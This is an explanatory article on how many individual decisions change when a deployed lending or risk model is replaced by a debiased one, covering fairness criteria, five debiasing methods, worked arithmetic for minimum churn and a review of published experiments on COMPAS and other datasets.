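# Prediction churn from fairness interventions: how many individual decisions change when a deployed model is debiased, and why it matters

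## Background: replacing a model in use with a fairer one

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra help. When such a model turns out to disadvantage a group, the organisation that runs it can replace this *old model* with a fairer *debiased model*. Some people then get a different decision from the one the old model would have given them. Each such case is a *flip*, and the share of all cases that flip is the *churn* between the two models. Krco, Laugel and colleagues found in *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) that two debiased models can match in accuracy and fairness and still differ widely in churn.

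The American lending platform Upstart faced this question in practice. Its model assesses loan applications using traditional factors such as credit score and income, and less common ones such as education and employment history. In 2017, staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, wrote that they had no present intent to recommend action against the company over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (CFPB, 2020). A lender could reasonably take such a letter to mean that its model had passed a review, although the letter does not certify the model as fair.

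Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored Upstart's lending under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups, reported in November 2021 that Black applicants were approved significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. The firm had not adjusted for creditworthiness and did not treat the gap as a violation by itself, but its method required a search for a less discriminatory model that predicted about as well when a gap was that large. By September 2022 the firm had identified an alternative that would likely have been viable, but Upstart had since updated its model, so the firm recommended repeating the search on the newer version. Upstart disagreed with the proposed alternative, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). When the monitorship ended in March 2024, the parties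 still could not agree on how to judge the performance of such an alternative.

If Upstart had made the switch, some applicants would have gained a loan and others might have lost one. How many depends on how the replacement works, including how a model's output becomes a decision.

### From a score to a decision

A model of this kind usually produces a score, which the organisation turns into a yes or a no with a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of FICO credit scores, where a higher score means the applicant is more likely to repay, and the lender lends to everyone above the threshold. If the threshold is 600, an applicant who scores 610 gets the loan and one who scores 590 does not. Raising the threshold excludes more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid.

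A decision can flip because the threshold or the applicant's score changes. Moving the threshold from 600 to 620 affects only people who score between those values, while a new scoring formula can affect anyone. Debiasing methods differ largely in which of the two they change.

### What counts as fair

Common debiasing methods compare rates between groups defined by a *protected attribute*, such as sex or race. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions, so a lender that approves 40% of men and 40% of women satisfies it. The *p%-rule* measures any shortfall by dividing the lower group's acceptance rate by the higher group's. Approving 30% of women and 40% of men gives 75%, and 100% means parity. American employment guidelines contain a test of this form, the "four-fifths rule", which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues,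 2018) quotes. Under this rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so an employer at 75% falls short.

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, takes account of what people go on to do. It requires true positive rates (the share approved among those who would repay) and false positive rates (the share approved among those who would default) to be equal across groups. A lender that approves 80% of future repayers and 10% of future defaulters among both men and women meets this requirement. Krco and colleagues measure departures from it by adding the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates. If the rates for women were 70% and 15% instead, the score would be 0.10 plus 0.05, or 0.15. Zero means no gap in either rate.

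A model can satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity. If 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants would repay, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would satisfy equalized odds, but its p%-rule would be 83%, so it would fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out such a model. They also repeat an older objection that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

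The argument for demographic parity is that the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, start from data in which past decision-makers favoured one group. If "qualified" in the data means "hired by a biased manager", a model that matches the data perfectly reproduces the manager's bias and still satisfies equalized odds. The argument is stronger for hiring records than for loan repayments, where the outcome is closer to a plain fact, though repayment is recorded only for people who received a loan.

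The choice of fairness criterion affects which decisions change. Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay a loan, so a lender that needs to raise women's approval rate from 30% to 40% can approve any ten more women per hundred. Equalized odds favours changes that correct the old model's errors, but like demographic parity, it constrains only group rates and doesn't specify which individuals' decisions should change.

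### Five ways to debias a model

Surveys sort debiasing methods into three families by when they intervene. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, *in-processing* changes the training itself, and *post-processing* changes the finished model's outputs. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, tie the choice of method to what an organisation can access. An organisation that holds the data but not the model can pre-process, while in-processing requires control of the training. Post-processing requires neither the training data nor control of the training, so it is the natural option for a firm that bought its model from a vendor.

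The table lists the five methods that Krco and colleagues compared, with the criteria for which they used each one.

| Method | Family | Starts from | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations (LFR) | Pre-processing | A newly trained model | Demographic parity |
| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | A newly trained model | Either |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) | In-processing | Newly trained models | Either |
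| Reject option classification (ROC) | Post-processing | The old model's output | Demographic parity |
| Threshold optimisation (TO) | Post-processing | The old model's output | Either |

*Learning Fair Representations* (LFR; Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) replaces each applicant's record with a blend of prototype records, weighted by how closely the applicant resembles each one. Training sets the prototypes so that each has the same average weight in both groups, while the blend keeps as much other information as possible and still predicts the outcome. The new model uses only the blend, so two applicants with quite different scores under the old model may now get similar ones.

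*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes adversarial debiasing, which trains a predictor alongside a second network, the adversary. The adversary is trained to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Each training step adjusts the predictor to lower its own error and raise the adversary's. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictor is penalized only when its output reveals more about the group than the outcome already does.

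A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows which individual decisions change. Each applicant has a measurement *u* and belongs to group 1, which tends to have higher values of *u*, or to group 0. Ordinary training produced roughly the formula 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*, where *r* is the group number, and adversarial training produced roughly 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6. If a positive total means acceptance, the old formula accepts members of group 1 above *u* = −1 and members of group 0 above *u* = 0. The debiased formula swaps those cut-offs. The decision therefore changes for everyone with *u* between −1 and 0, from yes to no in group 1 and from no to yes in group 0. These applicants make up about a fifth of all cases under the paper's distribution.

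**EGR**, the procedure of Agarwal and colleagues, trains a model, checks where it violates the fairness criterion, adjusts the penalty for each possible error, and trains again. If too few women are approved, the next round penalizes refusing a woman more heavily. The result is a weighted collection of models, and the system draws one at random for each prediction. It does this because a random mixture can balance accuracy and fairness better than any single member. An applicant who applies twice with the same details could therefore be approved once and refused the next time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no decisions to choices among several classes.

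**Reject option classification (ROC)** relabels only the cases about which the old model is least certain. Kamiran and colleagues define a band around the threshold, for example all probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 when the threshold is 0.5. Within the band, every member of the disadvantaged group gets a yes and every member of the favoured group gets a no. They reason that a biased decision-maker can sway the outcome of a borderline application but can hardly turn down an outstanding one, so past discrimination is most likely to have affected the borderline cases.

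Threshold optimisation (TO), which follows Hardt and colleagues, keeps the old model's scores and sets a separate threshold for each group. An example in the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, uses a hospital readmission model with thresholds chosen to equalise true positive rates. A woman scoring above 0.110 gets a positive prediction, and a woman scoring between 0.096 and 0.110 gets one with probability 0.371. For men, the upper and lower cut-offs are 0.104 and 0.099. Predictions between the cut-offs are randomised because a single fixed threshold per group seldom equalises the rates exactly.

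Under equalized odds, TO can change the decision for a patient with any score, not only for borderline cases. It may have to make its predictions worse for the group it predicts best, and it does so by sometimes ignoring the score and deciding by a weighted coin toss. In Fairlearn's example with race as the protected attribute, this happens for about 45% of Asian patients. TO also requires each person's group at decision time, and Fairlearn's documentation warns that separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment under American anti-discrimination law. Because TO leaves the model itself unmodified, the Alan Turing Institute's *Threshold Optimiser* page recommends it for fairness concerns that arise after deployment.

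The "Starts from" column of the table matters most for churn. ROC and TO take the old model's output as their input, and would reproduce every old decision if ROC's band had zero width or TO's thresholds were left unchanged. LFR, adversarial debiasing and EGR start from the training data, and their standard objectives contain no term for agreement with the old model, though some later methods add one. A newly trained model can therefore disagree with the old one about people whose treatment did not affect the gap between groups.

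### Where the word "churn" comes from

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, most of them at Google, defined churn as the expected percentage of cases on which two models predict different classes. Madani and colleagues had called the same quantity "disagreement" in 2004, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out. Churn in this sense is unrelated to customer churn, the loss of a company's customers.

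The Google work was about ordinary upgrades, with no fairness aim. Suppose version A is right on 90% of cases and version B on 91%. With those accuracies, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. It is 1% if B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes a further 1% of cases. It is 19% if the two versions are never wrong on the same case, because B then gets wrong 9% of cases that A had right, and gets right the 10% that A had wrong.

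Cormier and colleagues preferred the 1% upgrade for two reasons. Needless changes confuse users and disrupt any software that relies on the predictions, and they also make it harder to tell whether the upgrade is an improvement. Checking ten changed answers is enough for statistical significance if all of them are corrections, but it takes almost 1,000 if only 10 in 19 are.

In that setting, a flip is good if it corrects an error and otherwise wasteful or harmful. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) concentrates on "negative flips", where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. This distinction fits debiasing less well. A lender may have to change a decision that was correct according to the record, because the group's acceptance rate has to change or because nobody trusts the record.

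Krco and colleagues brought this concern to fairness research in 2023, when they measured churn from debiasing, the share of decisions that change, and called it "impact size". They argued that an organisation has reason to want a new model that stays close to the one in production, since experts may have validated the old model and changing decisions may reduce customers' trust. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) studied a related problem called *multiplicity*, in which many models with about equal overall scores disagree on individuals. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) then connected multiplicity with churn from ordinary updates. One of their examples is a loan applicant whom the old model would have approved and the updated model denies.

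Krco and colleagues illustrate the fairness version of the problem with a few applicants and two possible replacements for a biased model. The first replacement refuses a man whom the old model accepted, while the second accepts a woman whom it refused. The two replacements have the same accuracy and p%-rule value, but the first accepts a third of the applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

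## Counting the changed decisions and working out how many are unavoidable

To measure the churn between two models, an organisation runs both on the same applicants and compares the decisions case by case. For a sample of *n* applicants,

churn = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)]

Here *x* is one applicant's record, *f*(*x*) is the old model's decision and *g*(*x*) is the debiased model's decision. The term after Σ equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they agree, so churn is the average of these ones and zeros. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the same formula and call it the "intervention rate". They point out that it is the error rate with the old model's decisions in place of the true answers, so any software that computes accuracy can compute churn.

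### Why accuracy does not reveal churn

When a yes-or-no decision flips, exactly one of the two models is right, so each flip is either a correction or a new error. The change in accuracy depends on the difference between the number of corrections and the number of new errors, while churn depends on their sum.

Churn is at least the difference between the two models' error rates and at most their sum, so the upgrade from 90% to 91% accuracy described earlier can flip between 1% and 19% of decisions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves the upper limit, which holds because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The range widens as models get less accurate. In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) give the example of a 70% accurate model and a 75% accurate replacement, which can differ on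 between 5% and 55% of cases.

Large disagreements between models of similar accuracy also occur in real data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) sampled models whose error was within two percentage points of the best achievable on a German credit dataset. On average, about 12% of predictions flipped.

### A worked example

Fairness scores reveal churn no better than accuracy does. For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 loan applicants, 600 men and 400 women. The old model accepts 30% of the men and 10% of the women, and the debiased model accepts 22% of each group.

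| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Old model accepts | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Upward flips | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Downward flips | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Debiased model accepts | 132 | 88 | 220 |

The flips add up to 16 + 64 + 60 + 12 = 152, so churn is 15.2%. This figure can't be worked out from the acceptance rates alone. A different debiased model could also score 100% on the p%-rule by refusing all 220 people whom the old model accepted and accepting 132 other men and 88 other women. That would make 440 flips, a churn of 44%.

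Some of the 152 flips change the groups' acceptance rates, and the rest cancel out. Among the men, 64 downward flips and 16 upward flips leave 48 fewer men with a loan. Because 48 downward flips alone could have changed the men's acceptance rate by the same amount, the men's 80 flips consist of 48 net flips and 32 *offsetting flips*, 16 in each direction. The women's 72 flips consist of 48 net flips and 24 offsetting flips. In total, there are 96 net flips and 56 offsetting flips.

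For any group with *U* upward and *D* downward flips, the net movement is the difference between *U* and *D*, and the number of offsetting flips is twice the smaller of the two. This split doesn't identify individuals. For example, 16 of the 64 newly refused men offset the 16 newly accepted men, but the data don't determine which 16.

Offsetting flips contribute nothing to demographic parity, but they can still be useful. If the debiased model accepts 16 men who would repay and refuses 16 who would default, the lender gains. But if the flips come only from a slight shift in the decision boundary, 32 men have received a different decision for no benefit to anyone. The count is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the flipped applications to tell which has happened.

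### The smallest number of flips that achieves parity

The old model leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates. Accepting one more woman raises the women's rate by 1/400, or 0.25 points, and refusing one more man lowers the men's rate by 1/600, or about 0.17 points. Accepting two more women therefore closes as much of the gap as refusing three more men.

The cheapest way to reach parity is to use only the more effective kind of flip. Accepting 80 more women brings their rate to 30% and closes the gap. Refusing 120 more men also closes it, at 10%. A mixture of the two takes between 80 and 120 flips. The *minimum churn* for parity is therefore 80 flips in 1,000, or 8%. As a general formula,

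minimum churn = share of the smaller group × gap

which here gives 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

A lender with a fixed lending budget cannot simply accept 80 more people. It has to refuse one man for every extra woman it accepts. Each such pair closes 1/400 + 1/600 of the gap, or about 0.42 points, so parity takes 48 pairs, or 96 flips. The general formula is now

minimum churn with acceptances fixed = 2 × share of one group × share of the other × gap

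which gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.096. If the groups are the same size, both formulas give half the gap, and keeping the number of acceptances fixed costs no extra flips.

The number of unavoidable flips in the worked example thus depends on a business decision about how many loans to make. If the lender had to keep its total at 220 loans, 96 of the 152 flips were unavoidable and the other 56 were excess. If it could have made 80 more loans, a different debiased model could have reached parity with 72 fewer flips. An organisation that reports excess churn should therefore state which minimum number of flips it used.

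An overall churn figure can also hide how heavily the flips fall on one group. With 80 upward flips, churn is only 8%, but 20% of women get a different decision and no men do. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proved a limit on accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains that this means that, under demographic parity, the error rate in at least one group must be at least half the difference between the groups' true outcome rates. If we treat the old decisions as the true outcomes, the error rate is the share of decisions that flip. So if the groups' old selection rates differ by 20 points, at least 10% of one group must get a different decision, whatever the method.

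### The same count in earlier work on relabelling

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders derived these quantities while working on training data. Their method, called massaging, goes back to their 2009 paper *Classifying without discriminating*. It changes some "no" labels in the disadvantaged group to "yes" and the same number of "yes" labels in the favoured group to "no", and then trains a model on the altered data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the number of changes needed in each direction as

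gap × size of one group × size of the other ÷ total

For the 1,000 applicants this is 0.20 × 600 × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 48. That makes 48 promotions and 48 demotions, the same 96 changes as before. The calculation keeps the number of favourable labels fixed because a bank may have a limited number of loans, or a university a limited number of places.

Their example has ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a gap of 40 points, and the formula gives one change in each direction. To decide whose label to change, they rank applicants by their estimated probability of a favourable outcome. They promote the refused woman with the highest estimate, 40%, and demote the accepted man with the lowest, 69%.

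Massaging changes labels in the training data, and a model trained on the changed labels need not reproduce them, so relabelling 96 records could flip more or fewer than 96 decisions among new applicants. But Kamiran and Calders also apply the arithmetic directly to a model's decisions. In a proof about how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer, they show that the two formulas above give the smallest possible disagreement between a model and a less discriminatory version of it, with and without a fixed number of acceptances.

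That proof also shows how much accuracy random flips lose. If a model is right in 70% of cases, about 70% of randomly flipped decisions were right before the flip and 30% are right after it. Every ten flips therefore lose a net four correct decisions on average, so 80 flips lose 32 and 152 lose about 61. Flipping decisions for applicants close to the threshold reduces the loss, because the old model was least certain about them.

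### Stopping short of full parity

Many organisations aim for a p%-rule of 80% rather than full parity. In the example, the old model has a ratio of 10% ÷ 30%, or 33%. If the lender reaches 80% only by accepting more women, their rate must rise to 24%, which is 80% of the men's 30%. That means accepting 96 women instead of 40, or 56 flips. If it does so only by refusing more men, their rate must fall to 12.5%, since the women's 10% is 80% of that. That means accepting 75 men instead of 180, or 105 flips.

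| How the lender reaches the target | Flips for a p%-rule of 80% | Flips for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts more women | 56 | 80 |
| Accepts more women and refuses equally many men | 74 | 96 |
| Refuses more men | 105 | 120 |

Aiming for 80% rather than 100% avoids 24 flips if the lender accepts more women, but only 15 if it refuses more men. Accepting more of the disadvantaged group takes fewer flips than refusing more of the favoured group whenever the target is below the size of the favoured group divided by the size of the disadvantaged group. With 600 men and 400 women this ratio is 1.5, so accepting women takes fewer flips for every target up to 100%. With 400 men and 600 women it would be 0.67, and refusing men would take fewer flips for an 80% target.

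### The best use of a limited number of flips

An organisation might instead set a limit on churn and ask how much fairness it can achieve within that limit. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) answer this for the p%-rule in Proposition 4.4 of *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*. If *K* decisions are flipped, and *K* is not large enough to overshoot parity, the highest p%-rule can always be reached by using every flip to accept people in the disadvantaged group or every flip to refuse people in the favoured group.

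The proof is short. Let *w* be the number of women the old model accepts and *m* the number of men. Of the *K* flips, *a* are acceptances of women and the other *K* − *a* are refusals of men. The new p%-rule is

*C* × (*w* + *a*) ÷ (*m* − *K* + *a*)

where *C* is the number of male applicants divided by the number of female applicants. Turning one refusal into an acceptance adds 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Adding 1 to both raises a fraction below 1 and lowers a fraction above 1. The fraction is below 1 if *w* is less than *m* − *K*, whatever the value of *a*. The p%-rule therefore either rises with every such exchange or falls with every one, and the best choice lies at one end:

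- If *K* is less than *m* − *w*, the organisation should only accept more women.
- If *K* is greater than *m* − *w*, it should only refuse more men.
- If they are equal, every mixture gives the same result.

Differentiation gives the same answer. The derivative with respect to *a* is *C* × (*m* − *w* − *K*) ÷ (*m* − *K* + *a*)², and its sign does not depend on *a*.

The published proof has two slips that matter to anyone who implements it. It gives the numerator of the derivative as *w* − *K* − *m*. Because *w* is smaller than *m* in that proof, this is always negative, which would make refusing men always the better choice. The next step correctly compares *K* with *m* − *w*. The proof then swaps the labels of the two actions. When *a* = *K*, every flip is an acceptance, but the text assigns this case to refusals. The proposition is unaffected.

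In the worked example, *m* − *w* is 180 − 40 = 140. This is more than the number of flips either approach needs for parity, so the lender should always accept more women rather than refuse more men. With 60 flips, accepting 60 more women raises the p%-rule from 33% to 83%. Accepting 30 more women and refusing 30 more men raises it to 70%, and refusing 60 more men raises it to 50%.

The answer changes if women are the larger group. Suppose there are 400 men and 600 women, with the same acceptance rates of 30% and 10%. The old model now accepts 120 men and 60 women, so *m* − *w* is 60. With 50 flips, accepting women gives a p%-rule of 61% and refusing men gives 57%. With 70 flips, accepting women gives 72% and refusing men gives 80%. An organisation that wanted only to minimise churn would then reach parity by refusing 80 of the men it had accepted and accepting no additional women.

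Di Gennaro and colleagues note that their result ignores accuracy and requires knowing each person's group. The second limitation applies to all the minimum counts above. A lender that may not use sex in its decisions cannot change the outcomes of 80 women without affecting any men. It has to change how the model treats features that are more common among women, and some men share those features. The minimum is therefore a benchmark, and a method that changes more decisions is not necessarily badly designed.

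### Equalized odds

Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, so we have to do the arithmetic separately for those who would repay and those who would default. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in the example would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 300 | 200 |
| Old model accepts, of these | 174 (58%) | 30 (15%) |
| Would default | 300 | 200 |
| Old model accepts, of these | 6 (2%) | 10 (5%) |

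Among applicants who would repay, the acceptance rate is 43 points higher for men than for women. Closing that gap takes 86 flips if more women are accepted, or 129 if more men are refused. Among applicants who would default, the rate is 3 points higher for women, and closing the gap takes 6 flips if more women are refused, or 9 if more men are accepted. The minimum churn for equalized odds is therefore 86 + 6 = 92 flips, or 9.2% of applicants. This is the earlier formula applied to each outcome separately, with the two results added. For each outcome, the gap is multiplied by the number of people with that outcome in the smaller group, as a share of all applicants.

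After these 92 flips the model accepts 120 women, or 30%, which matches the men's rate. Parity alone needed only 80 flips and gave the same acceptance rates. Equalized odds requires the extra 12, which switch six women who would repay from refusal to acceptance and six who would default from acceptance to refusal. These 12 flips leave the women's acceptance rate unchanged, but under equalized odds, flips offset each other only if they happen in the same group and among people with the same true outcome.

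Parity alone does not produce this result. If all 80 extra women would default, the gap among repayers would remain at 43 points. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a model accepts every repayer and no defaulter in one group, and every defaulter and no repayer in the other. If half of each group would repay, both acceptance rates are 50% and parity is exact, but the true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

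The figure of 92 flips depends on knowing who will repay, which no lender knows when it decides. A method that uses only each applicant's group and the old model's decision can't pick out 86 women who would repay from the 360 whom the old model refused. Of those 360, 170 would repay and 190 would default, so choosing at random would, on average, approve more defaulters than repayers.

Jiang and Dobriban give the equations for such a method. For each group, let *p*₁ be the probability of accepting someone whom the old model accepted, and *p*₀ the probability of accepting someone whom it refused. Then

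new true positive rate = *p*₁ × old rate + *p*₀ × (1 − old rate)

and the same equation holds for the false positive rate. A lender that wants particular rates can solve these two equations for *p*₁ and *p*₀. If either comes out below 0 or above 1, the method cannot reach those rates. The expected share of flips in the group is the share the old model accepted times (1 − *p*₁), plus the share it refused times *p*₀.

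No valid probabilities bring the women to the men's rates of 58% and 2%, because the old model separates repayers from defaulters too poorly among women and random changes cannot add information. With these equations, the fewest flips come from leaving the women's decisions alone and making the men's decisions worse until the men's rates match the women's. This requires *p*₁ = 0.225 and *p*₀ ≈ 0.046 for the men. On average, the method refuses 139.5 of the 180 men whom the old model accepted and accepts 19.5 of the 420 whom it refused. That is 159 flips, none of which benefits a woman, compared with 92 with perfect knowledge.

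A method that uses the old model's scores can do better than this, because a refused woman with a high score is more likely to repay than one with a low score. Retraining with data that predicts women's repayment better could bring the count still closer to 92. High churn under equalized odds can therefore result from a poor method of selecting which decisions to change, or from a lack of the information needed to select them well.

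### Which applicants to count

Measuring churn requires only the two models' decisions, not the true outcomes. Goh and colleagues therefore propose measuring it on a large set of unlabelled cases, which are usually easy to collect. A lender, for example, can use last quarter's applications without waiting years to find out who repaid.

The sample must include people whom the old model refused. Lenders often have their best data on borrowers, since only borrowers have a repayment record. If the lender in the example counted flips only among its 220 borrowers, it would find 76 downward flips, a churn of about 35%. It would miss all 76 upward flips, so the debiased model would appear only to take loans away.

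The sample should also have the same mix of groups as the people who will apply. The minimum churn for parity is 8% when women make up 40% of applicants, but 10% in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, even if each group's acceptance rate is the same in both cases.

The cases should be new to both models, because a model's decisions on its training cases may not represent its decisions on new ones. Earlier work on multiplicity tended to count disagreements on the training data, while Watson-Daniels and colleagues use unseen test cases. Goh and colleagues recommend a fresh test sample for every comparison between a deployed model and a candidate. If a team reuses one test set and deploys whichever model does better on it, its models gradually adapt to the peculiarities of that set. Goh and colleagues also suggest labelling only the cases on which the two models disagree, since the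 others cannot affect which model is more accurate.

Churn should also be measured against the model in use. Jiang and Dobriban report interventions on only 3% of cases in ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting income from American census records, but accuracy fell from 79% for the original model to 69%. Churn can't be smaller than the difference between the two models' error rates, so at least 10% of the original decisions must have changed. The 3% figure is lower because it counts changes from an intermediate version of the model, whose thresholds for each group the method may already have adjusted. An organisation that wants to know how many customers would get a different decision needs the count from the original model.

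Some debiasing methods decide certain cases randomly, so the number of changed decisions varies from run to run. If the old model refuses an applicant and the debiased model accepts her with probability 0.371, she adds 0.371 to the expected number of changed decisions. Averaging everyone's probability of a changed decision gives an estimate of churn that doesn't depend on a single random draw. The churn in the decisions the organisation actually issues will still differ a little from this average.

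### Sampling error

A churn of 15.2% in 1,000 applicants is an estimate of the rate among all future applicants. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(churn × (1 − churn) ÷ *n*)

which here is 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 13.0% and 17.4%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 20,000 applicants, which is feasible when the count needs no outcomes.

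Estimating flip rates takes more data when the group is smaller or the flips are rarer. The 12 women who lost a loan are 3% of the women in the sample, with a margin of about 1.7 points, so the true rate could easily be as low as 1.5% or as high as 4.5%. The minimum churn is uncertain too, because it depends on the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates under the old model. In this sample the gap is 20 points with a margin of 4.7, so the minimum churn for parity is 8% with a margin of about 1.9. A debiased model with a measured churn of 9% may therefore have made no avoidable flips.

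These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of applicants. They don't include retraining noise, meaning the decisions that would change if the organisation trained the debiased model again.

### Score changes that cross no threshold

Churn counts only changes in the decision. If the threshold is 0.50 and an applicant's estimated probability of repaying rises from 0.55 to 0.90, she gets the loan both times, so there is no flip. If another applicant's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, that counts as a full flip, although the model's estimate has hardly changed.

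A score change that leaves the decision the same can matter more than one that flips it. A lender may use the same score to set the interest rate or the credit limit, so the first applicant might get a much better offer. If the lender later moves its threshold, score changes that didn't affect the decision before can turn into flips.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proposes measuring such changes with *surrogate churn*. For each case, the measure divides each model's probabilities for the possible answers by that model's highest probability, adds up the absolute differences between the two models and halves the total. It then averages the results over all cases. The first applicant above contributes 0.35 and the second 0.04, on a scale where moving from certain refusal to certain acceptance counts as 1. An adjustable exponent makes the measure less sensitive to small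 differences in confidence, and as the exponent grows, surrogate churn approaches ordinary churn.

Di Gennaro and colleagues found hidden changes of this kind when they plotted new scores against old ones for two debiasing methods, using data on American law students. The methods had similar accuracy and fairness, but adversarial debiasing scattered the scores widely even for people whose decision stayed the same. The researchers' own method, which penalizes changes from the old scores, kept the new scores much closer to them.

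## How many decisions the common debiasing methods change

In an experiment published in 2023 and extended in 2024, Krco and colleagues applied several debiasing methods to the same prediction tasks and counted the decisions that flipped. They found that similarly fair and accurate models can differ widely in churn. This result holds up, although some of the published figures contradict each other. In the data that allow the closest comparison, more than half of the difference in churn between two methods comes from which group's acceptance rate they change, and the rest comes from flips in opposite directions that cancel out.

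### The experiment

Krco and colleagues used five public datasets commonly used to test fairness methods. On half of each dataset, they trained a neural network to predict as well as possible, with no fairness aim, which served as the old model. They then trained or adjusted debiased models on the same half, counted how many decisions flipped in the other half, and averaged the counts over ten runs. They chose a neural network because adversarial debiasing requires one.

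| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Groups | Old model's p%-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Men, women | 36% |
| Dutch | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Men, women | 46% |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Reoffending within two years | White, non-white | 54% |
| Bank | 45,221 | Taking out a term deposit | Aged 33–60, other ages | 55% |
| Credit | 30,000 | Defaulting on a payment | Men, women | 85% |

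No organisation was using these networks, so the flips are changes in predictions on old records. "Accepted" means getting the favourable prediction, which on COMPAS is that the person will not reoffend.

The comparison is only informative if the debiased models have similar scores, so the researchers tuned each method's settings, such as the width of ROC's band or the weight of the adversary. In 2023 they reported that the scores on each dataset were within 4% of each other, except for equalized odds on COMPAS. But their table also shows a wider spread on the Dutch data, where accuracy under demographic parity ranged from 70% to 76%. The 2024 revision added EGR, which often scored well below the other methods.

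### Demographic parity on COMPAS

The old model predicted correctly for 73.9% of the people in COMPAS. The table shows the average results for the methods that aimed at demographic parity. The last two columns follow from the churn and the change in accuracy.

| Method | Churn | Accuracy | p%-rule | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 13.6% | 69.8% | 95.8% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
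| TO | 16.0% | not reported | not reported | – | – |
| Adversarial | 16.5% | 73.1% | 89.4% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| LFR | 24.5% | 70.0% | 95.6% | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| EGR | 31.1% | 62.1% | 96.0% | 9.6% | 21.5% |

ROC and LFR differ by only 0.2 percentage points in both accuracy and p%-rule, so someone who compared only these usual scores would have no reason to prefer either. But LFR changed the prediction for 245 people in every 1,000, while ROC changed it for 136.

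LFR corrected about 5.5 percentage points more of the old model's errors than ROC did, but it also introduced about that many more new errors, so the two methods were almost equally accurate.

EGR had the highest churn, but it isn't directly comparable with the other methods because it was less accurate. Its accuracy was 8 points below ROC's and 12 points below the old model's, so at least 12% of predictions had to change for that reason alone. Only 31% of its flips corrected an error. Random flips would have corrected an error almost as often, about 26% of the time, because that was the old model's error rate.

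That result may reflect how EGR was set up here more than the method itself. Krco and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with gradient-boosted trees, a type of model that combines many small decision trees. On the Adult dataset, EGR reached 84.6% accuracy and a p%-rule of 95.8% with these trees, up from 77.0% and 90.6% in the main experiment. This made it fairer and more accurate than LFR and ROC.

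Adversarial debiasing is harder to rank because it changed slightly more predictions than ROC and ended further from parity, but was 3 points more accurate. An organisation could reasonably prefer it to ROC.

### How many of the COMPAS flips were avoidable

To compare these counts with the minimum churn, we need each group's acceptance rate and size. The study gives the acceptance rates for three of the methods:

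| Dataset and group | Old model | ROC | Adversarial | LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, white | 74.3% | 41.9% | 60.8% | 54.5% |
| COMPAS, non-white | 39.7% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| Dutch, men | 65.3% | 30.7% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Dutch, women | 29.8% | 29.8% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Adult, men | 27.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Adult, women | 8.8% | 8.8% | 14.1% | 17.9% |

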